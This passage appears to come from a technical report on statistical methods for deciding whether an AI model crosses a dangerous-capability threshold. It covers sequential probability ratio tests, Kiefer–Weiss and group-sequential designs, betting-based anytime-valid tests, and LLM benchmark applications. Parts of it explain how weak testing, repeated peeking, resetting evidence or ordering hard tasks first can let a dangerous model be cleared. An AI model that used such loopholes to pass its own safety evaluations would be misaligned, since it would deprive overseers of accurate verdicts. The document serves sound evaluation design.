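| Evaluators must show danger | It correctly goes without safeguards, and testing can stop at any time. | **Hard case.** It lacks safeguards it needs, unless more trials rule it in. |

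Under the second rule, with a 20% threshold and 100 trials, evaluators would need at least 28 successes to conclude with 95% confidence that a model is above the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 25% would go without safeguards about 72% of the time, and one at 30% about 30% of the time. With only ten trials, evaluators would need five successes, and even a model at 40%, twice the threshold, would go without safeguards 63% of the time, compared with less than 1% in 100 trials.

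A developer who wants to avoid safeguards therefore benefits from weak testing. A letter in veterinary medicine, *Letter regarding “Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs”*, describes the same problem in a study that compared a short and a long course of medication. If researchers assume that two treatments are equally good until the data show otherwise, anyone who wants that conclusion has reason to collect as little data as possible. The letter calls this "a perverse incentive". Assuming a difference until the data show otherwise removes it. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, a paper on genetically modified crops, explains that assuming a difference makes those who claim safety responsible for running large enough experiments. In the worked example, a developer who must rule out danger can't clear any model with fewer than 14 trials.

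In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for cyberattacks that requires evaluators to show that a model is dangerous. A model would need enhanced safeguards once its rate of completing a test attack called The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The token limit, test set-up and number of trials would be fixed in advance. They prefer this rule to a threshold such as 5% because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, and because any specific rate would be easier to dispute.

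A model meets the rule when the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues intend this to keep the verdict from depending on one chance result, but a single success is always enough. With one success in ten trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.25%. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of failing all ten trials and not being subject to the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues also list models with no successes in ten trials as having a success rate below 5%, although rates up to 26% are plausible after ten failures.

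### Two opposed hypotheses

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) combines both burdens of proof in one procedure. The auditor uses earlier results to choose each test case and looks for a failure mode, which is a sufficiently common group of inputs on which the system's average score falls below a target. The paper is about reliability, but evaluators looking for a dangerous capability face a similar problem.

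The procedure tests two null hypotheses, which are assumptions that stand until the data overturn them. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists. It puts the burden of proof on those who claim there is a problem, because the auditor has to find a failure mode to overturn it. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within m observations. This puts the burden on those who claim there is no problem, and the system passes the audit if the data overturn the auditor's null.

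A weak auditor may find nothing in a flawed system, in which case both assumptions are false. The paper's main result is that the two assumptions become exact opposites as the budget grows, provided the auditor's strategy always converges on a failing group if one exists. Passing the audit then certifies the whole system. With a weaker auditor, a pass means only that this audit found nothing.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the auditor can report a failure at any time but can't reliably pass a system before reaching the budget. Until then, an audit that is about to find a failure mode can look exactly like one that never will. Any procedure that passed sound systems early more than 5% of the time would also pass some flawed ones early that often. Once the auditor reaches the budget, it can test both assumptions together, and the overall chance of a wrong verdict stays within α because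 the two assumptions can't both be true.

In simulations with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave an AI system a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where to look could prove the weakness with 15 to 25 observations. Audits that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the flawed system. When the system had no weakness, the adaptive auditors needed substantially more observations to pass it, because they were better at finding the groups on which it did worst. A more thorough search makes a pass more meaningful but requires more observations.

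Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Independent experts would present the risk case, arguing that the system is dangerous. Regulators could fund these experts so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

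## Stopping early when two success rates are fixed in advance

In a fixed-size test of 135 trials, evaluators run all of them even if the model fails the first 60. A sequential test can stop early, which saves the most trials on models far from the threshold but can require more trials than the fixed-size test on borderline ones.

### Why repeated checking inflates the errors

The test that clears a model with at most 13 successes in 100 trials has a 4.7% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is exactly 20%. If evaluators also check the results halfway through and clear any model with at most 5 successes in 50 trials, the same model has a 4.8% chance of passing at that point. With two chances to pass, it is cleared 7.7% of the time. The additional false clearances come from runs that have few successes in the first 50 trials but would have ended with more than 13.

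The overall chance of a false positive rises with the number of looks at the data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reports that when researchers test at the 5% level on every look, this chance is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. Ten looks raise it less than ten independent tests would, because the looks share much of their data. Pocock's figures are for normally distributed measurements, but *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* finds similar rates for success-or-failure data, above 8% with two looks and 11% with four.

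*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) warns robotics researchers against extending a fixed-size test and then rerunning the analysis, which inflates the error in the same way. In Pocock's earlier survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 teams had analysed results while the trial was still running, and most of the teams had no rule for when to stop.

### The sequential probability ratio test

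The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It works as follows:

1. Choose an unsafe rate and a safe rate. In the worked example, the unsafe rate is the 20% threshold, and the safe rate is 10%, a level at which evaluators want to be confident of clearing a model.
2. Start a running total at zero and add each trial's evidence for the safe rate, on the same logarithmic scale as before: a failure adds 0.118 and a success subtracts 0.693.
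3. Clear the model if the total reaches ln((1−β)/α). Stop without clearing it if the total falls to ln(β/(1−α)). Otherwise, run another trial.

Most published comparisons of these tests use equal error limits, so α and β are both 5% here unless stated otherwise. This puts the boundaries at +2.94 and −2.94. At the upper boundary, the record is 19 times as likely for a model with a 10% success rate as for one with a 20% success rate, which keeps false clearances to about 5%.

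Evaluators can apply the rule without calculating logarithms during the test. One success offsets about six failures. After every trial, evaluators compare the number of successes with 14.5% of the number of trials, and they continue testing while the two differ by less than about 3.6. The table shows the rule after a few of those trials.

| Trials so far | Clear the model if successes are at most | Stop without clearing if successes are at least |
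|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 8 |
| 50 | 3 | 11 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 |
| 200 | 25 | 33 |

Checking the results after every trial requires stricter cutoffs than checking once at the end. A fixed test of 100 trials would clear a model with 13 successes, while the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) would continue. A model that never succeeds needs 25 trials to be cleared, instead of the 14 that would be enough with a single check.

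The error rates are approximate because the total can jump past a boundary, especially after a success, which moves it by 0.69. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) calculates that boundaries of 2.88 for clearing the model and −2.70 for stopping without clearing it bring both error rates very close to 5%.

### How many trials the test takes

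The average number of trials is the average total at the end of the test divided by the average change per trial. A model with a 10% success rate ends near +2.94 in 95% of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5%, so its average final total is 2.65. Each trial adds 0.037 on average, which gives 72 trials. For a model with a 20% success rate, the average final total is −2.65 and each trial subtracts 0.044 on average, which gives 60 trials.

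At a true rate of about 14.5%, the expected gains and losses cancel, so the total reaches a boundary only through random fluctuation. This takes about 106 trials on average. The next table gives Wald's approximations for this and other rates, with both error rates set at 5% and at 0.1%.

| True success rate | Chance of clearance (5% errors) | Average trials (5% errors) | Average trials (0.1% errors) |
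|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 38 | 89 |
| 10% | 95% | 72 | 188 |
| 14.5% | 50% | 106 | 584 |
| 19% | 8% | 68 | 189 |
| 20% | 5% | 60 | 155 |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 23 | 55 |
| Fixed-size test, any rate | | 135 | 479 |

The fixed-size figures are exact counts from Novikov and colleagues; the bell-curve formula gives 133 and 468. With 5% error rates, the SPRT takes fewer trials on average than the fixed-size test at every true rate. With 0.1% error rates, it takes about 100 more than the fixed-size test for a model in the middle, because a running total without drift takes a number of trials proportional to the square of the distance to the boundary. Lowering the error rates from 5% to 0.1% moves the boundaries out by a factor of 2.3, which multiplies the average number of trials by about 2.6 for a model at 10% and by 5.5 for one at 14.5%. The fixed-size test grows by a factor of 3.5.

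If the developer accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm, as in the original worked example, the fixed-size test takes 82 trials. The SPRT takes an average of about 52 for a model with a 10% success rate and 30 for one with a 20% success rate, and its average is never more than about 56, whatever the model's success rate. The saving for a model at 10% is close to 40%, the largest that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report for their sequential test.

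The model at 19% needs only 68 trials in the table, although classifying it correctly takes thousands, because the SPRT usually misclassifies it. In 92% of tests, the SPRT stops without clearing the model, which is a false alarm. The test guarantees its error rates only for success rates of 10% and below or 20% and above. The range between is an indifference zone, where evaluators have agreed in advance to accept either verdict.

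Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the SPRT needs the fewest trials on average, at both the safe rate and the unsafe rate, of any test with error rates no higher than its own. One procedure is rarely the best in both cases. But the theorem applies only to independent trials and to models exactly at one of the two rates, not to models in between. It also concerns only the average number of trials and doesn't limit how long a single test can last.

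*Fading Boundaries* (Fauß and Poor, 2020) shows how much this matters with a test of a 20% success rate against an 80% one, with error rates of about 0.01%. When the true rate is 20% or 80%, the SPRT takes about a third as many trials as a fixed-size test. When the true rate is 50%, it takes about four more trials than the fixed-size test on average, and about one test in twenty takes more than 65.

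### Limiting the worst case

In the 1950s, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test keeps both error rates within their limits and has the smallest average number of trials at the true success rate where that average is highest. The Kiefer–Weiss problem, as it is now called, has no simple formula for its solution, but Novikov and colleagues solve it numerically for success-or-failure data.

The method assigns a penalty to each trial and to each kind of error, and assumes a true success rate between the two fixed in advance. It works backwards from the last trial the test could need, through every possible number of successes. At each point it compares the penalty for stopping with either verdict to the expected penalty for continuing. It then adjusts the penalties until the error rates meet their limits, and adjusts the assumed success rate to the value at which the test takes longest.

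As Fauß and Poor describe, the boundaries of the resulting test start further apart than those of the SPRT, then move closer together until they meet. Evaluators therefore need strong evidence to stop early, but less as the test continues. The table gives Novikov and colleagues' results for testing 10% against 20% when the true rate is about 14%.

| | SPRT | Kiefer–Weiss test | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|
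| 5% errors: average trials | 107 | 95 | 135 |
| 5% errors: 99% of tests end within | 410 | 205 | 135 |
| 5% errors: maximum | none | 308 | 135 |
| 0.1% errors: average trials | 583 | 364 | 479 |
| 0.1% errors: 99% of tests end within | 2,280 | 592 | 479 |
| 0.1% errors: maximum | none | 721 | 479 |

For someone who has to book computing time, the difference in the longest tests matters more than the difference in averages. However, the Kiefer–Weiss test takes somewhat longer on clear cases. *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2022) compares it with the SPRT for success rates of 5% and 8%, with trials in groups of three. With a 5% chance of error, the Kiefer–Weiss test takes 5 to 6% more groups than the SPRT when the true rate is 5% or 8%, and 11% fewer when it is in the middle of that range. With a 0.1% chance of error, it takes 16 to 18%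 more groups at 5% or 8% and 38% fewer in the middle.

Novikov and colleagues doubt that a test should be chosen for its performance when the true success rate lies between the two fixed rates, since its verdict there is about as informative as a coin flip. Their point about the verdict is fair, but the developer still has to pay for the trials.

A simpler remedy is to run the SPRT with a maximum number of trials. Fauß and Poor say practitioners usually prefer this because the Kiefer–Weiss test is harder to design, and the ordinary boundaries remain usable unless the maximum is very low. If a model that reaches the maximum isn't cleared, the limit can't add false clearances, though it will add false alarms. Snyder and colleagues' test for comparing two robot control policies also has a maximum, and ends without a verdict if the evidence is still weak at that point.

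Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, solve a stricter version of the problem. The original assumes that a model has the same success rate in every trial. They drop this assumption when limiting the length of the test, and require the average number of trials to stay within a set limit for every possible sequence of results. A test that meets this requirement and stops based only on the results can't make fewer errors than a fixed-size test. Their solution makes fewer errors by sometimes stopping at random.

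The test tracks the remaining trial budget and the evidence so far. When the remaining budget is unlikely to change the verdict, the test chooses at random between stopping, which saves the remaining trials, and continuing with a larger budget. The probabilities are set so that the average budget stays the same. In one example, the success rates are one third and two thirds, the budget is ten trials, and the first three trials are all successes. Seven trials remain, but continuing is worthwhile only with eight, so the test continues with a budget of eight with probability 7/8 and otherwise stops.

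With an average of 20 trials, this method lowers the sum of the two error probabilities by about 15%, from about 0.13 to 0.11. In 100,000 simulated tests, half ended within 16 trials, but the longest took 2,150. Fauss and colleagues say that numerical problems may affect such extreme values. Even so, a developer with a fixed budget could not rely on the average, and would find it awkward to explain to a regulator that a random draw had ended the testing of a dangerous model.

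### Testing in batches

In the SPRT, evaluators check the result of each trial before starting the next. This is impractical when a single run on a simulated network takes 15 hours and evaluators run many in parallel. In a group-sequential test, they check the results only after each batch. Pocock developed his version for cancer trials, where doctors may have to wait months to see whether a treatment has worked.

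Pocock's method applies the same stricter significance level at every look. Researchers must fix the number of looks in advance. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, they test at 2.9% for two looks, 1.6% for five and 1.1% for ten. Pocock illustrates this with a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations. At the fifth and last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. This difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it didn't meet the 1.6% level required for five looks.

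For the worked example, evaluators could use two batches of 50 trials. If the model succeeds at most 4 times in the first batch, they clear it and stop. If it succeeds 9 or more times, they stop without clearing it. Otherwise they run the second batch and clear the model if it has at most 12 successes in total. A model with a 20% success rate passes 3.6% of the time and one with a 10% rate passes 81% of the time, so this plan meets both of the developer's original limits. The plan can take up to 100 trials, but it averages about 55 for a model at 5%, 76 at 10% and 64 at 20%, compared with 82 for the fixed-size test.

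Another common design, by O'Brien and Fleming, is much stricter at the first looks than at the last. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, its cutoff, in standard errors, is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so with five equally spaced looks the first cutoff is 2.2 times the last. Testing rarely stops at the first look, but the design adds little to the maximum number of trials. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data*, one early look raised the maximum from 500 to between 502 and 519. The design therefore suits evaluators with a tight limit on total trials, while Pocock's suits those who expect most models to be clear cases.

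Pocock notes that after the decision to stop a trial, results from patients already in treatment may alter the final comparison. Evaluators face the same problem with runs that are unfinished when a batch crosses a boundary, and should decide beforehand whether those runs will count.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM Research applied Pocock's method to AI evaluation. They simulated evaluations using existing results for 206 models that process images and text, on a benchmark of about 14,400 questions. Each evaluation began with 600 questions and added 100 at a time. Stopping once the 95% confidence interval had narrowed to 2.5 points on either side of the score took 80% fewer questions than running the full benchmark.

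This saving comes from accepting a less precise score, so it doesn't show how quickly evaluators can classify a model against a threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes stopping when an estimate is precise enough from stopping when the evidence is sufficient to decide between two hypotheses. An interval of 2.5 points on either side of the score is too wide to classify a model one point from the threshold.

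Arviv and colleagues also describe a threshold-crossing rule, which stops testing as soon as the score can be confidently placed above or below a set value. In one experiment, they discarded models that scored below 60 points and stopped testing the others once the interval had narrowed to 2 points on either side. This took an average of 30% of the questions, compared with 50% without the cutoff, and 86 models were discarded early. That average includes many models with scores far from 60. A model with a score of 61 could finish with an interval from 59 to 63, which still contains the cutoff.

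In their comparisons between pairs of models, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions when the two models differed by more than 2 points. The test typically needed the whole benchmark when the difference was less than 1.2 points.

### Choosing the two rates

Evaluators should set the unsafe rate at the threshold itself. Designers of computerised exams place the two rates on either side of the pass mark. If evaluators did the same with a 20% threshold, using rates of 15% and 25% and 5% errors, an SPRT would clear a model at exactly 20% about 45% of the time. The 5% limit on false clearances would apply only to models at 25% or above.

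A lower safe rate shortens the test but makes models above that rate less likely to be cleared. If evaluators set it at 5%, a model with a 5% success rate needs only about 28 trials on average, but one with a 10% rate has just a 60% chance of clearance. If they set it at 19%, a model at 19% needs about 8,400 trials on average, and one midway between the two rates needs about 13,600. A fixed-size test would need about 17,000. Early stopping roughly halves the number of trials needed to resolve a one-point gap, but that number still grows with the inverse square of the gap.

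An SPRT gives little indication that the true rate lies between the two chosen rates. A fixed-size test shows how far the result is from the cutoff, and so how much confidence it deserves. An SPRT always ends close to one of its boundaries, so the only sign of this, as Fauß and Poor point out, is an unusually long test. In the worked example with 5% errors, a test that is still running after 200 trials must have between 26 and 32 successes, an observed rate of 13 to 16%. That strongly suggests that the model is in the indifference zone. A short test doesn't rule this out, since a model at 15% may reach either boundary early by chance.

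The model's behaviour must also stay the same throughout the test. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that stopping decisions may become invalid if the model changes during the evaluation or if evaluators choose later tasks based on earlier results. If evaluators chose the two rates badly, they have to start a new series of trials, because changing the rates halfway through and keeping the old results would again give the model extra chances to pass. Alternatively, they can start with a test that doesn't require them to name a safe rate.

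## Testing when the distance is not known

Before the first trial, all the tests described so far require evaluators to choose a success rate at which they want to be able to clear the model. Evaluators rarely know the model's true success rate, and a bad guess makes the test too short or wastes trials. They can avoid this choice by using an anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often they check the results and whenever they stop.

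### Testing by betting

Anytime-valid tests are easiest to understand as a betting game. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each trial, bets part of it that the model will fail. The odds are set to be fair if the model succeeds exactly 20% of the time. Such a model fails four times in five, so the evaluator gains a quarter of the stake when the model fails and loses the whole stake when it succeeds.

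No staking plan makes money on average against a model at the threshold, and every stake loses money on average against a more capable model. The evaluator has an advantage only against a model below the threshold, so a large gain in wealth is evidence that the model is below it. The evaluator clears the model when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 in the worked example.

Suppose the evaluator always stakes half of the current wealth. Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 1.125, and each success multiplies it by 0.5. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, it is 0.94. If a model never succeeds, the wealth reaches 21.4 after 26 trials and the evaluator clears the model.

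Against a model with a 10% success rate, the best stake is half the current wealth. The multipliers 1.125 and 0.5 are the likelihood ratios for 10% against 20%, so the logarithm of the wealth is the running total in the sequential probability ratio test. Unlike that test, the betting game has no lower boundary, so an evaluator who is losing can keep playing.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) recommends reporting the outcomes of bets instead of p-values, on the grounds that p-values are too complicated for a wide audience. "We multiplied our money by 20 betting against this model being dangerous" is easier to explain to a regulator than a p-value of 0.05.

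### Ville's inequality

The guarantee comes from a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair or losing game, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Wₜ is the wealth after t trials, then for any model with a success rate of p₀ or more,

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose each gambler stops on reaching 20. The average wealth can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their money alone would push the average above 1.

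The limit covers all trials together, so evaluators can check the results after each one. It is also nearly exact. With half the wealth at stake, the final failure raises the wealth to between 20 and 22.5, so a model at exactly 20% has between a 4.4% and a 5% chance of ever being cleared.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) argue in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that statisticians should accommodate repeated checking, because decades of disapproval have hardly reduced it. They cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data.

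### Choosing the stake

The 5% limit on false clearances holds for any staking plan, but a poor plan can take far too long to clear a safe model. The best stake against a model with success rate q is a share 1 − q/p₀ of the wealth. The table shows roughly how many trials each of four such stakes takes, on average, to reach a wealth of 20.

| True success rate | Stake 75% (best for 5%) | Stake 50% (best for 10%) | Stake 25% (best for 15%) | Stake 5% (best for 19%) | All four mixed, at most about |
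|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 39 | 69 | 324 | 47 |
| 10% | 187 | 82 | 116 | 495 | 119 |
| 15% | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 358 | 1,046 | 523 |
| 19% | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | wealth shrinks | 9,465 | 13,800 |

An evaluator who stakes half of the wealth on each trial typically loses about 0.4% per trial against a model at 15%. The average wealth rises by 3% per trial, but only because of a few very lucky runs. The average logarithm of the wealth determines the typical result of a long series of bets, as John Kelly showed in 1956. About three tests in four would still eventually clear this model by luck, but in the rest the wealth would never reach 20, however long the test ran.

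Staking too much is worse than staking too little. With a model that succeeds 10% of the time, a 75% stake takes 187 trials, compared with 116 for a 25% stake. An evaluator who stakes everything can clear a model after 14 straight failures, the same number as in a fixed-size test, but if the model succeeds once, the evaluator has nothing left to stake and can never clear it. Ramdas and colleagues call staking everything "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it.

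One solution is to divide the starting wealth into four pots of 0.25 and bet each with a stake suited to a different possible rate. The evaluator clears the model when the pots add up to 20. At worst, the best pot has to grow 80-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 46% more trials than if the evaluator had known which of the four rates was closest to the truth.

The other solution is to learn the stake from the results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a rule called GRAPA, which chooses the stake that would have made the wealth grow fastest over the trials so far. For trials that end in success or failure, a version of it works as follows:

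1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each trial, estimate the success rate as (successes so far + ½) / (trials so far + 1).
3. If the estimate is 20% or more, stake nothing. Otherwise, stake a share 1 − estimate/0.2 of the wealth on a failure.
4. Run the trial. After a failure, add a quarter of the stake to the wealth. After a success, subtract the stake.
5. Clear the model if the wealth has reached 20. Otherwise, go back to step 2, or stop without clearing the model.

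After two successes in 20 trials, for example, the estimate is 11.9% and the next stake is about 40% of the wealth. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 21 trials, five fewer than with a constant stake of one half. The added ½ keeps the estimate above zero, so the evaluator never stakes everything. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cap the stake for the same reason. The evaluator can use any information from earlier trials to set each stake, but must set it before knowing the trial's result.

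*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a similar approach to decide when a language model's answers are reliable enough to act on. For each of 15 confidence levels, it bets against the assumption that acting at that level is unsafe. The safety margin is unknown, so the method bases the size of the bet on a running average of past results.

### Stopping, continuing and reporting

The wealth in such a game is an e-process. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) define an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process is a running series whose value is an e-value no matter when the evaluator stops. Statisticians have used such quantities for most of a century, though the names are only a few years old.

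If a developer runs 60 trials and ends with a wealth of 12, the model isn't cleared, but the developer can run more trials and continue from 12 without any correction. A fixed-size test doesn't allow this. Separate teams can also multiply their results if their trials of the same model are independent, so two teams that end with 5 and 4 get 20, which clears the model. If both teams analysed the same trials, they have to average their results.

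After a losing run, the developer can't reset the wealth to 1 and discard the earlier trials, since this would give the model another chance to pass. Low wealth also doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the evaluator may have bet badly or stopped too soon.

Evaluators can also show that a model is dangerous by playing a second game in which they bet on success. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2021), in *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*, describe how to pair two such tests and stop when either reaches its target. Each game limits the chance of one kind of wrong verdict, and with suitable bets the pair eventually classifies every model that isn't exactly at the threshold.

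Evaluators can also bet against every possible success rate in parallel, staking in both directions. At any moment, the rates against which they have not yet reached 20 form a confidence range. These ranges together are called a confidence sequence, and there is a 95% probability that every range in it contains the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its guarantee only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, an evaluator whose budget runs out early can still report a valid range for the model's success rate.

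### Two limits on every such test

Even with the best stake, the test needs at least ln(1/α)/KL trials on average. Agrawal and colleagues prove this minimum for any test that is sure to clear a safe model eventually.

The proof compares the evidence the test gathers with the evidence it needs. Each trial contributes KL on average, so the expected total is KL times the average number of trials. The test must be certain to stop for the safe model and stop with a probability of at most α for a model at the threshold, which requires an expected total of at least ln(1/α). The average number of trials is therefore at least ln(1/α)/KL, often called the Wald limit. In the betting game, the logarithm of the wealth has to reach ln(20), and no stake makes it grow by more than KL per trial on average.

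An evaluator who knew the model was at 19% could almost reach this limit by staking 5% of the wealth each time. But the same stake would lose money against a model at 19.6%. To clear every model below the threshold, the evaluator needs stakes suited to ever smaller gaps and has to divide the starting wealth among them. The shares for the smallest gaps therefore start with very little money and have to grow by a larger factor.

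In 1964, the statistician R. H. Farrell proved that some extra cost of this kind is unavoidable. As the gap shrinks, the average number of trials has to grow at least in proportion to

(1/KL) × ln ln(1/KL)

Agrawal and colleagues extend his result to a much wider class of problems. Their proof uses a series of models, each much closer to the threshold than the one before. The test has to clear each model within a certain range of trial counts, and these ranges don't overlap if the models' distances from the threshold differ enough. A model exactly at the threshold behaves so similarly to these models that it also has some chance of being cleared in each range. These chances must add up to no more than α.

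If the average number of trials were only a constant multiple of 1/KL, each range would add the same chance of a false clearance, and enough ranges would push the total above 5%. So the multiple has to grow with the logarithm of the number of ranges. The number of ranges grows with the logarithm of 1/KL, so the multiple grows with the double logarithm of 1/KL.

At practical gaps, the extra factor is small. The table leaves out constant multipliers, which the general theorem doesn't determine exactly.

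| Gap below the 20% threshold | 1/KL | ln ln(1/KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 27 | 1.2 |
| 1 point | about 3,160 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 points | about 320,000 | 2.5 |

Reducing the gap from ten points to a tenth of a point multiplies 1/KL by almost 12,000 but only doubles the extra factor. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas calculate that even for 10⁸⁰ trials, the double logarithm is only 5.2. The number of trials to plan for therefore depends mainly on the inverse square of the gap.

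Farrell's limit also allows exceptions. A test can be unusually fast at a few particular gaps, such as the one-point gap for which the evaluator chose a 5% stake, but not at the majority of gaps in a series that shrinks toward zero. Agrawal and colleagues also construct a problem in which the first observation reveals the size of the gap, so the extra factor disappears because the test no longer has to search for the right stake.

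### Models at the threshold

A model at exactly 20% counts as dangerous under the policy, so a test must clear it at most 5% of the time to meet its guarantee.

The same problem affects models just below the threshold, because any budget limits the number of trials. With at most 1,000 trials, even the best possible test clears a model at 19.9% only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% for a model at 20%. The test is sure to clear any safe model eventually only if the budget has no limit.

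### Independent and identical trials

The two lower limits assume that trials are independent and that the model has the same success rate in each. The 5% guarantee requires a somewhat weaker assumption. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that betting remains valid when trials influence one another, as long as the expected result of each trial, given the earlier trials, equals the value under test. For a one-sided threshold, the guarantee therefore requires that a dangerous model have at least a 20% chance of success in every trial, whatever happened earlier.

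An average success rate of 20% across tasks isn't enough. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time on 50 hard tasks and 35% of the time on 50 easy ones. If evaluators run the hard tasks first and always stake half of their wealth, they will clear this model about four times in five before they reach the easy tasks. Drawing each task at random from the whole set fixes this, but it doesn't help when trials share a hidden cause.

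### How tests adapt to unknown difficulty

Balsubramani and Ramdas (2016), in *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, study the closely related problem of detecting whether a coin is biased without knowing by how much. They add 1 for each head and subtract 1 for each tail. For a fair coin, the total after t tosses is typically about √t away from zero, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, it repeatedly comes close to √(2t·ln ln t) over an endless series. A test that checks after every toss therefore needs a boundary that grows slightly faster than √t.

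The total for a biased coin grows in proportion to t and eventually crosses this boundary, sooner if the bias is large. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed. The length of the test therefore adjusts to the difficulty of the problem, even when the size of the bias is not known in advance.

Balsubramani and Ramdas compare the average number of tosses in this test with the number an evaluator who knew the bias would choose for a fixed-size test. They prove that the ratio of the first to the second is at most 1 plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the tolerated chance of missing the bias falls. However, the term contains unspecified constants, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many extra tosses a test with a 20% chance of a false alarm would need.

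For a related test that compares two samples, they recommend a boundary that keeps the false-positive rate only approximately at α. They suggest a higher boundary for users who need strict control, and a developer who has promised a 5% limit on false clearances needs that control.

### Applications to language models

*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to benchmark scores. It aims to narrow the 95% range for a language model's score to five points while grading as few answers as possible. A smaller model predicts the results for ungraded answers. The method then grades more of the answers whose results are uncertain, and corrects the estimate for this uneven selection. The table gives the median number of graded answers on three benchmarks.

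| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Standard betting method | CELEUS without the smaller model | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method grades 54 to 62% fewer answers than the standard one. More than half of this reduction remains without the smaller model or the targeted selection.

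The experiments also show that a method without an anytime-valid guarantee can exceed its stated error rate. Cer-Eval, the method by Wang and colleagues, regroups the questions during the evaluation based on earlier results. In a simulation designed to test this weakness, its final 95% ranges missed the true score 16.1% of the time instead of at most 5%. The methods based on e-processes missed it 2.1% to 3.0% of the time.

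Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't expect the same savings. CELEUS reduces the number of answers someone has to grade, but it needs the model to answer every question first. In tests on a simulated network, running the model is the main expense.

The size of the question pool also limits precision. CELEUS widens the range for SST-2 by about 0.6 points on each side to allow for the chance that the questions don't represent the wider population. With only 500 questions, the same formula would add 6.6 points on each side, even if the evaluator graded every answer.

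In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) test whether the records of earlier models can help evaluators choose the most informative questions for a new one. They simulate sets of 500 questions and stop when the confidence sequence narrows to a target width, which they vary from 5 to 15 points. No selection rule is best in all their simulations, and choosing questions at random is often competitive.

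In one comparison, the selection rule uses the new model's true chance of answering each question correctly. Even then, a betting test that concentrates on the questions that seem most informative does much worse than one that chooses at random. If a question has only a small chance of being chosen, its result needs a large correction when it comes up. The evaluator has to keep all stakes small so that such a result doesn't wipe out the wealth, and the wealth therefore grows slowly.

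Evaluations also take longer when the new model differs substantially from earlier ones, because the earlier models' records predict its answers poorly. Poor predictions affect betting tests less than the more complex alternative that Hsu and Shekhar examine, and betting tests with random selection are competitive in all five simulated settings. They are therefore a sensible default for a frontier model, whose abilities may differ from its predecessors' in ways evaluators can't predict.

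## Errors that more trials do not remove

As trials accumulate, the observed success rate approaches the model's rate on these particular tasks, with this grader and set-up, which can differ from the true rate by several points. The trial counts so far don't account for this difference. If it is three points, even a million trials can't reliably show which side of the threshold a model is on when its true rate is two points away. Every test therefore has a smallest distance from the threshold that it can detect, and evaluators should estimate that distance before running trials.

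### Too few tasks

Suppose the 20% threshold applies to a model's average success rate over a broad family of attacks, such as takeovers of company networks, and evaluators have built 40 test networks. Some will be easy for the model and others almost impossible. A different set of 40 would give a different average, and rerunning the first set doesn't show how different.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split this uncertainty into two parts. With N tasks and T runs of each,

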